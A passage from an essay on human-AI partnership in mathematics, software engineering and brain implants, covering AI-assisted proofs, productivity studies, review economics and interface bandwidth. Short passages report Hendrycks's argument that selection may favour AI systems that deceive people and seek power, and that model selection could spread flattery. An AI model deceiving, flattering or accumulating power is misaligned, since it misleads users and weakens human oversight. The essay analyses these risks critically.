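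Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, of New York University, had spent almost a year on related problems with help from Claude and OpenAI's Codex. They had their breakthrough on 15 August, according to Willison. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reports that OpenAI's proof used an approach developed by the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, in which a smooth outside force pushes the fluid towards the breakdown. Buckmaster accused OpenAI of taking up the problem after hearing about his work and copying the unusual approach. OpenAI denied having any access to his work. Even on OpenAI's account, the 88 hours don't include the human work of developing the approach.

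Scientific American reports that Buckmaster also alleged OpenAI had offered him sole authorship of a paper about its result, which would acknowledge that its model had solved the problem. OpenAI usually signs such papers as a company, but Anthropic has listed Claude itself as an author. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* describes an August paper as written by the model.

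The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), which the International Mathematical Union endorsed in June, reserves credit for humans. It also objects to companies using published research without consent and bypassing peer review, according to The Next Web's *The world’s mathematicians just issued a formal declaration*.

This is difficult partly because an author's name has always shown both who had the idea and who will answer for mistakes. Naming Claude gives readers a more accurate history of the idea, but Claude can't lose its reputation or its job over an error. If only a person is named, someone is responsible for corrections, but that person may be credited with an idea they never had. PSI's arrangement is a sensible compromise. It disclosed what the AI had written, and Turturean took responsibility for the paper being correct.

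Taking responsibility for a proof is harder for someone who can't follow it. Conrad called it "frankly completely outrageous" that Alpöge had released one he did not fully understand. The organisers of STOC, a leading conference on theoretical computer science, now require each submission for 2027 to include a video in which an author explains the work. Authors may use AI, but the committee was concerned that it had become much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. An author who can't explain the proof will find it hard to make the video, though the video won't show who had the idea.

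### Problems as a proxy for understanding

Three days after OpenAI's announcement, Terence Tao published a declaration by 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics (*A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, 2026). They accepted that AI could solve major problems but objected to companies using those problems as benchmarks. They consider solving a problem "only a tool and proxy" for understanding.

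They argue that anyone who solved a famous problem used to have almost certainly found a new method, which other people would discuss, simplify and eventually put into textbooks. Working on problems also trained students. If companies aim directly at solutions, they can produce a great many without the insight or the training. OpenAI's Navier-Stokes paper was 166 pages long and had little of the usual explanation, according to Hindustan Times' *Top mathematicians are outraged by OpenAI’s methods*. Hugo Duminil-Copin, one of the medallists, compared this to being dropped on the summit of Everest instead of climbing it.

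A medallist who refused to sign offers one of the best examples of what they were worried about losing. Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, recalls trying to prove Fermat's Last Theorem when he was about 11. He looked at the differences between successive cubes, and then at the differences between those:

- cubes: 1, 8, 27, 64, 125
- differences: 7, 19, 37, 61
- differences again: 12, 18, 24
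- and again: 6, 6

He found that if you start with *n*th powers, you always end up with a row of the same number, *n*! (for cubes, 3 × 2 × 1 = 6). This did not prove Fermat's Last Theorem, but it helped him understand polynomials much better when he later studied them.

Gowers would not sign because he didn't think understanding was every mathematician's main goal. Some solve problems to gain understanding, but others, including him, mainly want to solve problems and need understanding to do so. He did not want to tell these problem-solvers that their temperament was wrong. He had reasons to resent AI himself, since his group in Cambridge had tried to make computers prove theorems by studying how people do it, and language models then succeeded without the group's insights. Vinge, too, had expected engineers to need such insights.

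Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, makes a stronger case for the machines in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026). He argues that mathematicians already build on theorems they haven't fully digested, such as the classification of finite simple groups, a central result in algebra whose proof takes up thousands of pages, more than any one person can absorb. In his view, they can likewise build on a machine's theorem if a proof assistant has certified it. Nguyen adds that finding longitude was once a great scientific problem, and nobody now regrets that GPS lets people do it without any expertise.

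He is right that people can use a theorem without understanding its proof, and hundreds of results that assumed the Riemann hypothesis are now better supported. But his comparison with the classification of finite simple groups overlooks the fact that somebody understood each part of that proof when they wrote it. Claude's parts of the Riemann proof may include steps that no person has ever understood, and mathematicians will have to study them to find out whether they contain ideas that work elsewhere.

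In the same publication, M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher in Munich, agrees that mathematics is about understanding but thinks the complaint comes a little late. He argues that universities and journals have rewarded people for decades for the number of papers they publish, so it would be strange to blame machines for becoming very good at producing them. This is a fair criticism of the profession, but it doesn't make the medallists wrong. Their position also protects people less than it seems to, because if AI learns to explain its proofs well, it will be able to produce understanding too, and people will need to do less of the explaining.

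### Working part, chooser or audience

Aaronson contributed actively to the 2025 discovery, and Alpöge appears to have done so in the November 2026 one. The mathematician Steven Strogatz compared Alpöge to "a very skillful jockey riding a really fast horse". An earlier attempt gives some idea of what Alpöge added. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) describes how a staff member simply told Claude to try to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Claude failed, but it did raise the proven minimum for the share of zeros that satisfy the hypothesis. Three months later, with Alpöge guiding it, Claude succeeded. Claude may also have improved in between, so this is only weak evidence about the effect of his guidance. A better test would give the same model the problem with and without his approach.

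The work of Buckmaster and Alpöge is slightly better evidence for the partnership. OpenAI's agents beat them to the prize problem in September, but in November the pair published a stronger result with Claude's help, in which no outside force acts on the fluid. The human-AI team had overtaken OpenAI's agents, though perhaps only because OpenAI had moved on to other problems, releasing 706 results at once in October.

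Mathew and Turturean mainly chose the problems, although Turturean also built the system. Other people had posed these problems long before, so a machine could have found them in a list. Deciding which new questions are worth asking takes more judgement, and AI is still weaker at open-ended research than at problems with a definite answer.

Specialists may have no part in a discovery and only read about it afterwards. Henry Yuen (2026), in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, describes his "complicated mix of feelings" when OpenAI's model solved a problem he had spent a couple of years on in graduate school. Such specialists still have work to do, because somebody has to find out what the proof means and teach it.

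Licklider's partnership between people and computers therefore still describes the Riemann proof, but not the work on the Jacobian or Aaronson-Ambainis conjectures, where people were needed before and after the discovery but hardly during it. Mathematics may have had a centaur phase in 2025 and 2026, when people and machines together did better than either alone, but nobody has tested this by giving people, machines and teams the same problems. Few people could steer a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and Alpöge, who could, wrote that Claude had "far outpaced" him near the end.

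## Software development: what markets reward, assistance or automation

Most programmers need an employer, whereas mathematicians can keep proving theorems by hand for as long as they enjoy it. Software companies spend their own money on programmers and AI agents, and they change the mix when that is profitable. Their choices are a good test of whether competition favours assistance or automation, which Vinge's argument left open.

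### What buyers want

Wilczek argued from the buyers' side that people want an edge over others, so they pay for better machine helpers and for ways to improve themselves and their children. On this view, competition keeps tying people more closely to their machines, because when a tool gives one programmer an edge, rivals buy it too, and the edge disappears until a better tool comes along. Users also adapt as the tools spread, and Wilczek expected people who grow up with these devices to be "cyborgs from the very beginning" and to think differently from today's adults.

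But Wilczek's list of what people want also includes servants, and a good servant can cook dinner without help. Wanting an edge could lead someone to buy either a tool that makes them better at a job or a machine that does the job for them.

The economist Erik Brynjolfsson argued in *The Turing Trap* (2022) that markets will favor automation over augmentation too often. A machine passes Alan Turing's test if it can pass for a human, and Brynjolfsson thought this ideal had led researchers to build substitutes for people. Workers augmented by machines are still indispensable and can insist on a share of the gains, but workers who are replaced lose that bargaining power. He called this a trap because they also lose much of their ability to change the arrangement. He also thought augmentation could create more value, because automation mostly makes existing things more cheaply. For example, if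 the ancient Greeks had automated all their work, they would have had plenty of pottery but no antibiotics.

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, gave an evolutionary version of the argument in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). He predicted that companies and armies that hand more decisions to AI will tend to beat those that wait for people, so AI systems will take over more roles. The systems best at getting themselves used will spread, and Hendrycks feared that deceiving people and acquiring power would help them do so.

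*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) is about what happens after people are no longer needed. Governments and companies serve people partly because they depend on them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI does the work and its output funds the state, people could lose their influence over governments and companies even if no machine rebels. Much of the appeal of the preference claim, that augmentation is the better path to choose, comes from this worry.

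### Where selection is literal

Natural selection needs variation, copying that preserves the differences, and some variants leaving more copies than others. AI models literally meet all three conditions. Developers train several versions of a model, run vast numbers of exact copies of the ones customers like, and retire the rest. They often build the next version by training an old one further, or by training a new one on its output, so traits can pass between generations.

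A small advantage, if it persists, is enough for one version to overtake another. Suppose one version does 10% of the work in some market and a rival does the other 90%. If the ratio of the smaller share to the larger grows by 5% a month, the smaller version will have 56% of the work after 50 months. This can happen without anyone deciding that it should win or noticing which of its traits customers are responding to. If that trait is flattery, the market will end up with more of it.

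For companies, selection is closer to an analogy. They differ from one another and some go bankrupt, but they don't have offspring. Successful habits spread because managers imitate one another, often badly. When a manager dismisses a reviewer after working out that the reviewer costs more than she saves, the manager's decision explains the dismissal, and selection adds little. Programmers don't inherit adaptations to the tools either, since each new cohort has to learn to use them for itself.

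This difference affects what people can do to prevent a bad result. Managers can foresee it and agree to avoid it, or a law can stop them, whereas selection among models favors whatever traits get them copied. Hendrycks's argument is therefore strongest as a warning about which traits will spread among AI systems. As a prediction that companies will remove people, it depends on ordinary costs, which are easier to calculate.

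### The price of a second look

Suppose that a company's AI does a small programming job, that a mistake costs the company $500, and that having a person review the job costs $20. The reviewer is worth paying if

*reduction in error rate × cost of an error > cost of a review*

With these invented numbers, she keeps her job only if she cuts the error rate by more than 4 percentage points. A 5-point cut saves $25, which is enough, but a 2-point cut saves only $10.

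The table assumes that she always catches half of the machine's errors and never spoils a right answer, which is generous.

| Machine's error rate | Error rate with review | Review saves | After paying for the review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | $25 | $5 gain |
| 4% | 2% | $10 | $10 loss |
| 1% | 0.5% | $2.50 | $17.50 loss |

In every row, the person and the machine together make half as many errors as the machine alone. By the override rule, this team beats the machine at any level of accuracy, but the company stops paying for it once the machine's error rate falls below 8%. The market can therefore end a partnership that is still the most accurate option. In chess, people played for interest and prestige, so a team could carry on until it stopped winning.

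The human reviewer also has to compete with cheaper automated ones. Suppose a second program checks each job for $1 and catches 40% of the errors. If the first machine's error rate is 10%, this program lowers it to 6%. The person can then remove only 3 more percentage points, which saves $15, so she loses work that she would have kept if the only alternative were no review.

Companies can keep human reviewers longer by having them check only the riskiest jobs. If the machine makes errors in 4% of jobs, and automatic tests can pick out the fifth of jobs that contains four fifths of the errors, the error rate in that fifth is 16%. Catching half of those errors saves an average of $40 per review. The Swedish breast-screening programme used its radiologists in much the same way. But if the machine's overall error rate falls to 1%, the same review saves only $10 and no longer pays for itself.

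The cost of a mistake matters at least as much as the error rate. If a mistake costs $50,000, as it might in a bank's payment system, a $20 human review pays for itself if it prevents one error in every 2,500 jobs. So people should stay involved longest where mistakes are expensive, if the company has to pay for those mistakes.

### The developers who thought they were faster

The calculation assumes that companies know how much people and machines help each other. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) found that even the people doing the work knew surprisingly little about this. The researchers ran the study at METR, a group that evaluates AI systems.

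Sixteen developers listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs, on open-source projects they had worked on for five years on average. The projects averaged more than a million lines of code and had strict standards. The researchers paid the developers $150 an hour and decided at random, with equal odds, whether they could use AI on each task. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

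Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, so a one-hour job took about 71 minutes. The developers had expected it to take 46 minutes, and after the study they thought it had taken 48. Economists and machine-learning experts had predicted about 37 minutes.

The developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most said they had to make major changes to its code. They spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output. They knew their projects well, and the slowdown was larger on the tasks they knew best. The AI lacked much of their unwritten knowledge of the projects, so explaining a task and checking the result could easily take longer than doing it.

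The study had only 16 developers, so the real slowdown could have been anywhere from 2% to 39%. Becker and colleagues also warned against applying the result to small new projects or unfamiliar code, where AI might help a great deal. But the developers' error about their own speed matters for any argument about markets, because people buy tools they think help them. If they can feel 20% faster while working more slowly, a tool can spread without giving anyone an advantage.

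The same group began a larger study in August 2025. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that ten of the original developers took 18% less time with AI and 47 new ones took 4% less, though both estimates were also compatible with no effect. The researchers consider the results unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI. The pay had also dropped to $50 an hour.

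Between 30% and 50% of the participants said they held back tasks that they did not want to risk doing without AI. One avoided submitting any task that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. Leaving out only a few such tasks can hide a large gain. For example, if nine tasks take two hours each with or without AI, and a tenth takes 20 hours without AI and two with it, AI cuts the total from 38 hours to 20, or by 47%. If the developer keeps the tenth task out of the study, AI appears to make no difference.

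Becker and colleagues therefore think AI probably did speed these developers up, and by more than their figures suggest. The refusals also support Wilczek's point that users adapt to their tools. One developer compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber.

Epoch AI later studied 41 people who work on OpenAI's Codex, estimating how many hours of effort each day's contributions represented. The share of working days with contributions worth at least 12 hours rose from about 7% in late 2025 to 25% in spring 2026. That suggests a large gain from AI, but the study had no comparison group, and people who build a coding agent are presumably unusually good at using one.

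Speed is also an incomplete measure, since a tool can help someone do unimportant work faster. In a survey, METR (2026) asked developers separately about gains in the speed and the value of their work.

### More code than software

Companies want working products, and writing code is only one step in making them. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) used records of about 300 million work events at 718 firms to compare early adopters of AI with firms that adopted it later or not at all. Coding agents increased the lines of code firms added by 30% and the number of pull requests (batches of changes submitted for review) by 23%. The estimated effect on finished work was not distinguishable from zero, and the data ruled out an increase of more than 12%.

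Much of the extra work was held up in review. Reviews took longer, reviewers wrote more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision. The comparison depends on the assumption that early and late adopters would otherwise have developed alike. Still, a study of more than 100,000 developers by Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang found a similar pattern. IT Brew's *Do AI coding tools actually make developers more productive?* reports that agents working alongside a developer raised lines of code by 741%, pull requests by 65% and software releases by 20%. According to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity*, more new apps reached the popular app stores, but downloads did not rise to match.

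Quality may suffer as well. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming by telling an AI what one wants, cites data from the analytics firm Faros AI on 22,000 developers. Individual output rose, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request grew several times faster.

A defender of augmentation can take some comfort from this, because it means that human reviewers are still doing something the company needs. But it also makes them the most expensive part of the process. Coey (2026) explains why with a simple model in which output is limited by whichever of two inputs is scarcer:

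*output = the smaller of A and B*

Here *A* is work that AI can do and *B* is everything else, such as knowing what to build and getting colleagues to agree on it. Suppose a team spends half its time programming and half agreeing on what to do. Halving the time spent on agreement raises output by a third. If AI has already cut programming time to nothing, the same change doubles output. Delays that used to be a nuisance become intolerable, and whoever removes them earns a large reward. Coey expects companies to remove them one at a time until the "centaur age" ends.

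Licklider wanted machines to take over everything except the thinking, and Coey points out that an employer will want to automate what remains too. But the model doesn't show that every bottleneck can be removed, and the need for trust between colleagues may be hard to eliminate.

### Who decides, and who does the work

Anthropic's Economic Index is the longest public series on whether people use AI to help with a task or to do it for them. A program sorts conversations with Claude into five types. Two count as automation. In *directive* use, the person hands over a task with little further involvement. In a *feedback loop*, Claude does the task and the person reports back on the result, for example by pasting in an error message. The other three types count as augmentation. They are *learning*; *task iteration*, in which the person and Claude refine something together; and *validation*,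 in which Claude checks the person's work.

Anthropic gives these figures for Claude.ai, its chat service:

| Sample | Augmentation | Automation |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 55% | 41% |
| March 2025 | 55% | 42% |
| August 2025 | 47% | 49% |
| November 2025 | 52% | 45% |

Anthropic (2026) reports that augmentation rose slightly again in February 2026. The index's June edition does not update the overall split between augmentation and automation. On its own, the series suggests that people have fairly steadily preferred working with the machine.

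It leaves out much of the programming, however, because coding has been moving from the chat service to agents and to the API, which companies use to build Claude into their own software. Anthropic (2025) analyzed coding in April 2025 and classified 79% of conversations with its coding agent, Claude Code, as automation, compared with 49% on Claude.ai. Later that year, Anthropic put the automated share of business use through the API at 77%. That share had dropped sharply by February 2026, but by then Claude Code made up much more of the API traffic and was splitting its work into small requests, so the two samples may not be comparable.

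The product people use seems to affect how much they delegate. Anthropic (2026) rated Claude's freedom to make decisions from 1 to 5 and found it 0.37 points higher in Claude Code than in chat and Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work. For example, a typical blog post took 13 rounds of back-and-forth in chat or Cowork but a single instruction in Claude Code.

The index's categories don't quite match the distinction between augmentation and autonomous AI. A feedback loop couples a person to the machine, yet the index counts it as automation. If only directive use were counted as automation, the automated share on Claude Code in April 2025 would be about 44%. Claude also assigns the categories, and the data cover only one company's customers.

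It is more useful to ask who makes which decisions. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. On average, people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do and 20% of the decisions about how to do it, much the same division that Licklider proposed in 1960. Claude took about ten actions per instruction.

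Knowledge of the subject helped. Sessions in which the person seemed to be a novice at the task ended in a verified success, such as passing tests, 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for people at an intermediate level or above. Training in programming mattered less. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs succeeded 34% of the time and everyone else 29%. An accountant who knows exactly which rules a script must follow can now get it written without a programmer, so programmers can lose work even when a person is still involved.

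The study covers only interactive sessions, so it could hardly have found work that people had stopped doing. In some software work, people no longer write the code. *Vibe Coding* reports that agents at the payments company Stripe produce more than 1,300 accepted pull requests a week that contain no human-written code. Stripe has thousands of engineers with excellent tools, yet it still pays for these agents. This is strong evidence against the economic form of the replacement claim, that well-equipped people make autonomous AI unnecessary.

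### Fewer beginners

So far, employment data mostly don't show companies replacing programmers on a large scale. Chen and Stratton found no significant change in employment after firms adopted agents. They could rule out a fall of more than 2.9% in total staff, but only a fall of more than 13.8% in engineers, so a loss of one engineer in eight would still be consistent with their results.

The clearer change is in hiring. In interviews for Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), people at 58 companies that use Claude described few layoffs but reduced hiring. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) had already reported signs of this in American payroll records. By July 2025, employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 had fallen nearly 20% from its late-2022 peak, while older developers had fared much better. Across occupations, the losses among young workers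 were concentrated where people used AI mainly to automate tasks. Higher interest rates and earlier over-hiring by technology companies may explain part of the fall.

Anthropic is an extreme case because it builds the agents that its staff use heavily. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026, agents working directly with employees logged six hours for every hour that employees worked. Diario TI's *Anthropic registra una menor proporción de contrataciones técnicas iniciales* reports that junior staff fell from 27% of new technical hires to 9%, although the company went on hiring more technical people overall. The number of code changes per engineer increased fivefold in six months.

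People are struggling to keep up with the agents. According to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*, the agents spend about 80% of their session time waiting for a person to respond. Wilmers and colleagues estimate that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents write. Employees have responded by building tools to monitor the agents. These tools are a new kind of augmentation, but they also leave employees relying on more software to know what the agents are doing.

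*Where Is the AI Jobs Apocalypse?* (McCrory, 2026), by Anthropic's head of economics, points out that AI does not yet systematically handle every task in any job, and that the American job market has stayed remarkably stable. Both are true, but a decline that starts with hiring takes years to show up in total employment. Hiring fewer juniors could also damage the partnership between programmers and AI, because experienced reviewers were once juniors who learned by writing the kind of code that agents now write. A company saves money by not training juniors, and can hope that another company will train them.

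### A "very brief" partnership

In February 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said on a podcast that software engineering was in a centaur phase, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic's CEO Says AI and Software Engineers Are in 'Centaur Phase'*. He cited chess as a precedent and warned that the phase might be "very brief". He also expected disruption to entry-level office jobs within a few years.

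Amodei sells the product that would end the phase, so his forecast also serves as advertising. The forecast is still more plausible than those of the 1960s, because machines can already do much of the job. In early 2025, according to Becker and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet working alone could often get the core of a task right on the developers' own projects, but left out tests or documentation. The best models now often finish jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more.

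It is harder to say whether the phase has begun or how far along it is. In the 2025 trial, experienced developers were faster without AI, so on those projects there was no centaur phase yet. By early 2026, many developers refused to work without it. Nobody has published a large trial since then that gives the same realistic projects to developers alone, agents alone and the two together. Without one, Amodei's claim that the combination does best is reasonable but unproven. If the phase turns out to be short, software will resemble mathematics, where the centaur phase seems to have been very brief.

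People may be needed for longer in work without a clear right answer. Anthropic asked about 9,700 Claude users what share of their tasks AI could do. Estimates from people with at least 15 years' experience were about 10 percentage points lower than those from people in their first year of work. Asked which tasks AI would never be able to do, respondents most often said it lacked the judgement and awareness of context their work required. These are only opinions, and the developers in the METR trial were wrong about how much AI was helping them.

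Hiring decisions are somewhat better evidence, because a company loses money when it hires badly. Wilmers and colleagues found that hiring managers at Anthropic increasingly emphasise autonomy and judgement relative to technical expertise and implementation. This suggests they still expect to need people to decide what is worth doing, though the finding comes from a single, unusual company.

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan (2026) argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that there is a "growing chasm" between what AI can do on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. They also expect the slow pace at which people and organisations change to limit how fast AI has effects, however quickly its abilities improve. Their view fits well with how slowly extra code has turned into finished software.

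Vaccaro and colleagues found in their meta-analysis that when the machine is weaker than the person, a team of the two has a good chance of outperforming either alone. The chasm therefore favours human-AI partnerships in research and design, but companies can also move work across it by making the work checkable. A vague request for a better checkout page becomes a checkable task once somebody has written tests for speed and completed sales, and an agent can then work on it overnight. The tests may miss something, such as whether customers trust the page, but they cost less than a designer. Coey's argument gives companies a reason to keep doing this even when the tests are only a rough substitute for judgement.

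### Steering the market

Some economists want governments to change what companies find profitable. Brynjolfsson objected that the United States taxes labour more heavily than capital, which rewards companies for automating. Daron Acemoglu, David Autor and Simon Johnson, in *Can We Have Pro-Worker AI?* (2023), proposed equal taxes on employing people and on owning machines and algorithms. They also wanted public money for research on tools that complement workers, and government experts to advise schools and hospitals on which tools to adopt.

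Part of their case is that a company can profit from automation that achieves very little. In the review example, when the machine's error rate is 4%, dropping the reviewer saves the company $10 per job, but she loses $20 in pay and there are twice as many errors. Acemoglu has called this "so-so" automation because it displaces people without making anyone much more productive. The reviewer may find better work elsewhere, in which case society gains.

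Equal taxes would probably have a modest effect on such decisions. If $3 of the $20 is tax and the government abolishes it, a reviewer has to cut errors by 3.4 percentage points instead of 4 to be worth employing. Reviewers who fall between those two figures would keep their jobs, but only until the machine improves a little more.

Making companies pay for the harm they cause could matter more. Suppose customers bear $300 of each $500 error. The company saves only $200 by preventing one, so it drops any reviewer who cuts errors by less than 10 percentage points, even though a cut of 4 points would make her worth her pay to society. Full liability would correct this, but it would not necessarily favour people, because the company could also respond by buying a better machine or a $1 checking program.

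A government could require human review, but it can't easily make reviewers check the work carefully. If a reviewer approves everything, the company spends $20 on a review that catches no errors. If she is diligent but less accurate than the machine, she may make its answers worse. A requirement makes most sense where somebody has shown that review catches errors, or where people want a human to be answerable for a decision.

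Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb raised a more basic objection in *Do we want less automation?* (2023), arguing that automating one person's skill can augment many other people. London taxi drivers used to spend years memorising the city's streets. Navigation apps automated that skill, which hurt the drivers who had it but greatly helped everyone who could now drive for a living without it. A tax on automation might have protected a few thousand experts but held back a much larger group with fewer advantages.

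Coding agents fit this description closely. They automate skills that programmers spent years learning, and they let accountants and lawyers build their own software. Even the company that makes Claude Code has trouble telling augmentation from automation. An official deciding whether to subsidise it as augmentation or tax it as automation would need to know who was using it and what those people could do before.

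## Brain implants and biological enhancement: can the human side be made faster?

Defenders of augmentation can reply that coupling humans to machines has failed only where the link between them is slow, since the people in these cases used keyboards, screens and written messages. Elon Musk gave a similar reason for founding Neuralink, which makes brain implants. He said in 2018 that fingers are too slow, so people need a fast connection to the brain to become "symbiotic with AI".

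A slow link doesn't explain most of the failures, though. A chess player with 35 legal moves needs to convey only about 5 bits to choose one, and correspondence players had days to do it. The kidney specialists who ignored GPT-5's correct diagnoses had already seen them on the screen. Software looks like a better case for a faster link, because Anthropic's agents spend most of their time waiting for a person. It would help if that person had decided and was still typing, but not if they were still reading the agent's work or deciding what to do.

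### Reading movement and speech

A brain-computer interface turns brain activity into commands for a computer. Neurons signal with brief electrical pulses, and the fastest interfaces detect these pulses through electrodes surgically implanted in or on the brain. The electrodes usually go in areas that control movement, which keep producing movement commands after a spinal injury or a disease such as ALS has stopped them from reaching the muscles.

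Each system needs calibration because nobody knows in advance which pattern of pulses corresponds to "bend the left thumb" in a particular brain. The person attempts movements or sentences the computer chooses, and a program called a decoder learns which patterns go with which attempts. The decoder can then predict what the person intends from brain activity alone.

BrainGate, a group of American universities and hospitals, used this method to let two people with paralysis type. Mass General Brigham's *Brain computer interface enables rapid communication for paralyzed people* explains that each letter on an ordinary keyboard layout corresponded to a finger and a movement (up, down or curled). A language model then corrected errors, so "thabk you", for example, could become "thank you". Brown University's *Brain computer interface enables rapid communication for two people with paralysis*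 (2026) reports that the participants needed as few as 30 sentences for calibration. One of them reached 22 words per minute, with 1.6% of the words wrong.

Speech implants work much the same way, but the electrodes cover the brain areas that control the lips, tongue and vocal cords. The decoder turns activity in these areas into speech sounds and then into words. Ta Nea's *Η ώρα της τηλεπάθειας ήρθε! Η Neuralink μετέτρεψε σκέψεις ασθενούς σε ομιλία* (2026) describes how Neuralink calibrated the implant of Kenneth Shock, who has ALS. Shock first said sentences aloud, then mouthed them silently, and finally imagined saying them without moving. A computer now speaks for him in a synthetic version of his own voice.

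*Superintelligence Superintimate* (2026) suggests that a decoder trained on recordings from many people might need only minutes of calibration with a new user instead of hours, though it calls this optimistic.

### How fast the implants are

To compare an implant with a keyboard, it helps to convert words into bits. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, count English text as about one bit per character, because readers can often guess the next letter. At five characters per word,

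*bits per second = words per minute × 5 / 60*

The table applies this formula to everyone.

| Method | Words per minute | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|
| Handwriting implant, 2021 | 18 | 1.5 |
| BrainGate typing implant, 2026 | 22 | 1.8 |
| Neuralink typing, fastest reported | 40 | 3.3 |
| Average typist | 51 | 4.3 |
| Stanford speech implant, 2023 | 62 | 5.2 |
| San Francisco speech implant, 2023 | 78 | 6.5 |
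| Advanced typist | 120 | 10 |
| Recommended speed for narration | 160 | 13.3 |

The two speech implants got about a quarter of the words wrong, so their speeds overstate their performance. The figure for the average typist comes from The New York Times (2024). Neuralink's result is self-reported. The company is aiming for 140 words per minute in its speech trial, according to Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026). That would match the speed of conversation, but Neuralink has not shown that it can be done.

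Implants do better at moving a cursor. A common test shows a grid of *N* squares and asks the user to select one after another:

*bits per second = log₂(N − 1) × (right selections − wrong ones) / seconds*

With 900 squares, one correct selection per second scores 9.8 bits per second. Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026), which summarises Neuralink's announcements, reports that several participants reached 8 to 10 bits per second and that one passed 10 in his first week. The company gives 8 to 10 as the range for an able-bodied person using a mouse.

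This is a remarkable result for someone who cannot move his hands, but it is not the same as typing 120 words per minute. The squares light up at random, while English is so predictable that picking one letter per second would produce only about 1 bit per second of text. Scores also depend on the test. *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse* measured a mouse at only 4.8 to 6.4 bits per second. Brainfingers, a device worn on the head without surgery, scored less than half a bit per second.

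These figures come from very few people. Neuralink had 21 participants worldwide in January 2026, and by the end of October no health authority had approved any of its devices for general use. The American regulator had given its speech implant a "breakthrough" designation, which can speed up a review but is not an approval. The BrainGate system is also experimental. Another company, Precision Neuroscience, got American clearance in 2025 for a thin sheet of electrodes, but only for up to 30 days in a patient.

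Vinge thought in 1993 that even 100 bits per second would greatly help stroke patients who could otherwise communicate only through menus. Thirty-three years later, the best cursor scores are about a tenth of that. The hardware may not be the limit. Paradromics (2026), another implant company, reports that its device can exceed 200 bits per second with a delay of 56 milliseconds. This figure predates the company's first long-term trial in people, and the test measured how much information the device picks up, not how fast anyone communicates.

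Vinge also suggested sending information into the brain through the optic nerve, at about a million bits per second. The nerve could carry 100 million bits per second if each of its roughly one million fibres fires 50 pulses per second at 2 bits per pulse. Vinge recognised that the difficulty is placing an enormous web of electrodes with great precision. Zheng and Meister wrote in 2024 that everyone with an electrode array in the eye was still legally blind. In a 2025 trial of a newer retinal chip, PRIMA, many participants with macular degeneration could read letters and words again. That is a great gain for them, but the implant is still far slower than ordinary sight.

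Vinge thought it would be vastly harder to add a new path to the brain than to use an existing one. He suggested that electrodes might have to be in place while the brain was forming, and proposed experiments on animal embryos.

### Ten bits per second

Zheng and Meister estimate that people act, perceive and think at about 10 bits per second. They count the outcomes a person could have produced, ignoring differences that don't matter to the task, and divide the information by the time taken. For example, an advanced typist produces 10 characters per second at about one bit each. How hard the typist hits the keys doesn't count, because it doesn't change the text.

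They also looked at tasks where people take in information before acting, because finger speed might limit typing. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's cube, puts on a blindfold and solves it from memory. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ arrangements, so a competitor who memorised one in 5.5 seconds took in 65 bits, or 11.8 bits per second. A memory champion who learned the order of a pack of cards in 12.74 seconds took in 17.7 bits per second. The eye's light-sensitive cells can pass on more than a billion bits per second, about 100 million times as much as a person uses.

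The figure of 10 bits per second is approximate. Zheng and Meister's own table includes 28 to 45 for reading and 30 to 50 for recognising objects. It gives 39 for speech in 17 languages but about 13 for listening to English, because the two calculations treat the predictability of speech differently. A safer estimate is that the known rates lie between about 5 and 50.

Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski published an objection to the estimate of 10 bits per second in 2025. As *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) summarises it, the limit seems to hold for deliberate thought but not for the unconscious control of movement, which uses most of the neurons in the central nervous system. Someone who trips and recovers, for example, processes a great deal of information without deliberate thought. The objection is a good reason not to apply the estimate to the whole brain,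 but it gives less support to the idea that thinking can be made faster. Sauerbrei called the findings on conscious tasks "airtight", according to Case Western Reserve University's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study estimating the human brain’s information* (2025).

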